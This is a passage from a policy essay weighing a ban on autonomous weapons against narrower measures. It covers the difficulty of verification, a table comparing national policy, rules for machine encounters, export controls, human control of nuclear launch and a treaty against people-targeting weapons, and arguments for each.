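Such limits might catch a large system that plans battles or advises commanders, but they would miss a drone like the Russian V2U, which runs its software on a cheap commercial computer. Confirming that a civilian data center was doing no military work would also be hard without looking inside it. The ban itself would not restrict makers of self-driving cars and warehouse robots, but serious checking could subject them to inspections, as it did chemical companies.

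Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that their proposals may be premature. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and no major power seems eager to open its military software to rivals. Critics also argue that arms control can reveal weaknesses or upset a balance that was keeping the peace. Fujimoto and Benz answer that governments should meanwhile proceed cautiously and keep talking.

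Verification therefore supports a treaty much less than it supported the ban on chemical weapons. The third condition is still partly met if the treaty leads law-abiding countries to build fewer of these weapons or makes them harder to buy. It would be risky to count on more than that from the main military powers.

### Measures that cost less

A ban must also meet the fifth condition, that no measure less burdensome than a ban would remove most of the danger. The dangers of autonomous weapons differ enough that different measures suit them.

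| Measure | Danger it suits best | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National policy and testing | One fault in thousands of weapons | One government | The same government can drop it |
| Rules for encounters between machines | Escalation at machine speed | The rivals in one region | New software can change behavior overnight |
| Export controls | Weapons in the hands of armed groups | The main suppliers | Cheap civilian parts are good enough |
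| Human approval of nuclear use | Launch on a false warning | Nine governments | Outsiders can't check |
| Treaty against weapons that target people | Mass killing without soldiers | Most governments and the main producers | The worst governments may ignore it |

National policy is the quickest to adopt, and an army already has reason to prevent a fault that could destroy its own fleet. The Pentagon can tighten its directive on autonomy in weapons without outside agreement, but it can loosen it the same way. Heritage Foundation's *A Manual Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict* argued in 2016 that the United States should resist a ban and work with like-minded countries on a manual explaining how existing law applies. Such a manual would help armies that want to follow the law, but it would not bind the others.

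Rules for encounters could require an autonomous ship to keep its distance from foreign vessels or give a recognizable warning before it fires. Scharre and Lamberth favor regulating behavior that rivals can see, because then it doesn't matter how each side writes its software. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on similar rules for their crewed warships in 1972. Such rules would place little burden on navies and address the danger of escalation more directly than a ban on attacking people.

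Export controls have worked best when a weapon is hard to build. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Nine have them today, and Scharre and Lamberth give the nonproliferation treaty much of the credit. The missile export regime has struggled because drones spread so quickly. Controls on advanced chips could slow the development of the largest military AI systems, but they can do little about the cheap computers used in drones. American restrictions in 2020 cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, but such controls also push the target country to make its own.

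An agreement to keep people in nuclear decisions offers the best trade-off. It requires only nine governments, several of which have already made similar pledges, and none would have to give up a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz add that each country should want its enemies to keep people in control, because an enemy's officer can refuse to act on a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did. Nobody could verify the promise from outside, but a government that secretly broke it would risk a war started by its own faulty software, so it would have less to gain from cheating than under most weapons bans. The exception is a country that wants automatic retaliation as a deterrent.

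A ban on all autonomous weapons therefore fails the fifth condition, because narrower measures would deal with much of the danger and let ships keep their automatic defenses. The case for the ban on weapons that target people is stronger, because the other measures do little to stop a government that wants to kill part of its own population. National policy can't help when the government is the threat, and such a government might also break a treaty. But a treaty could still make the weapons harder for such a government to obtain, if members agreed not to sell them. Governments have cooperated in this way since 1985 through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that restricts exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons.
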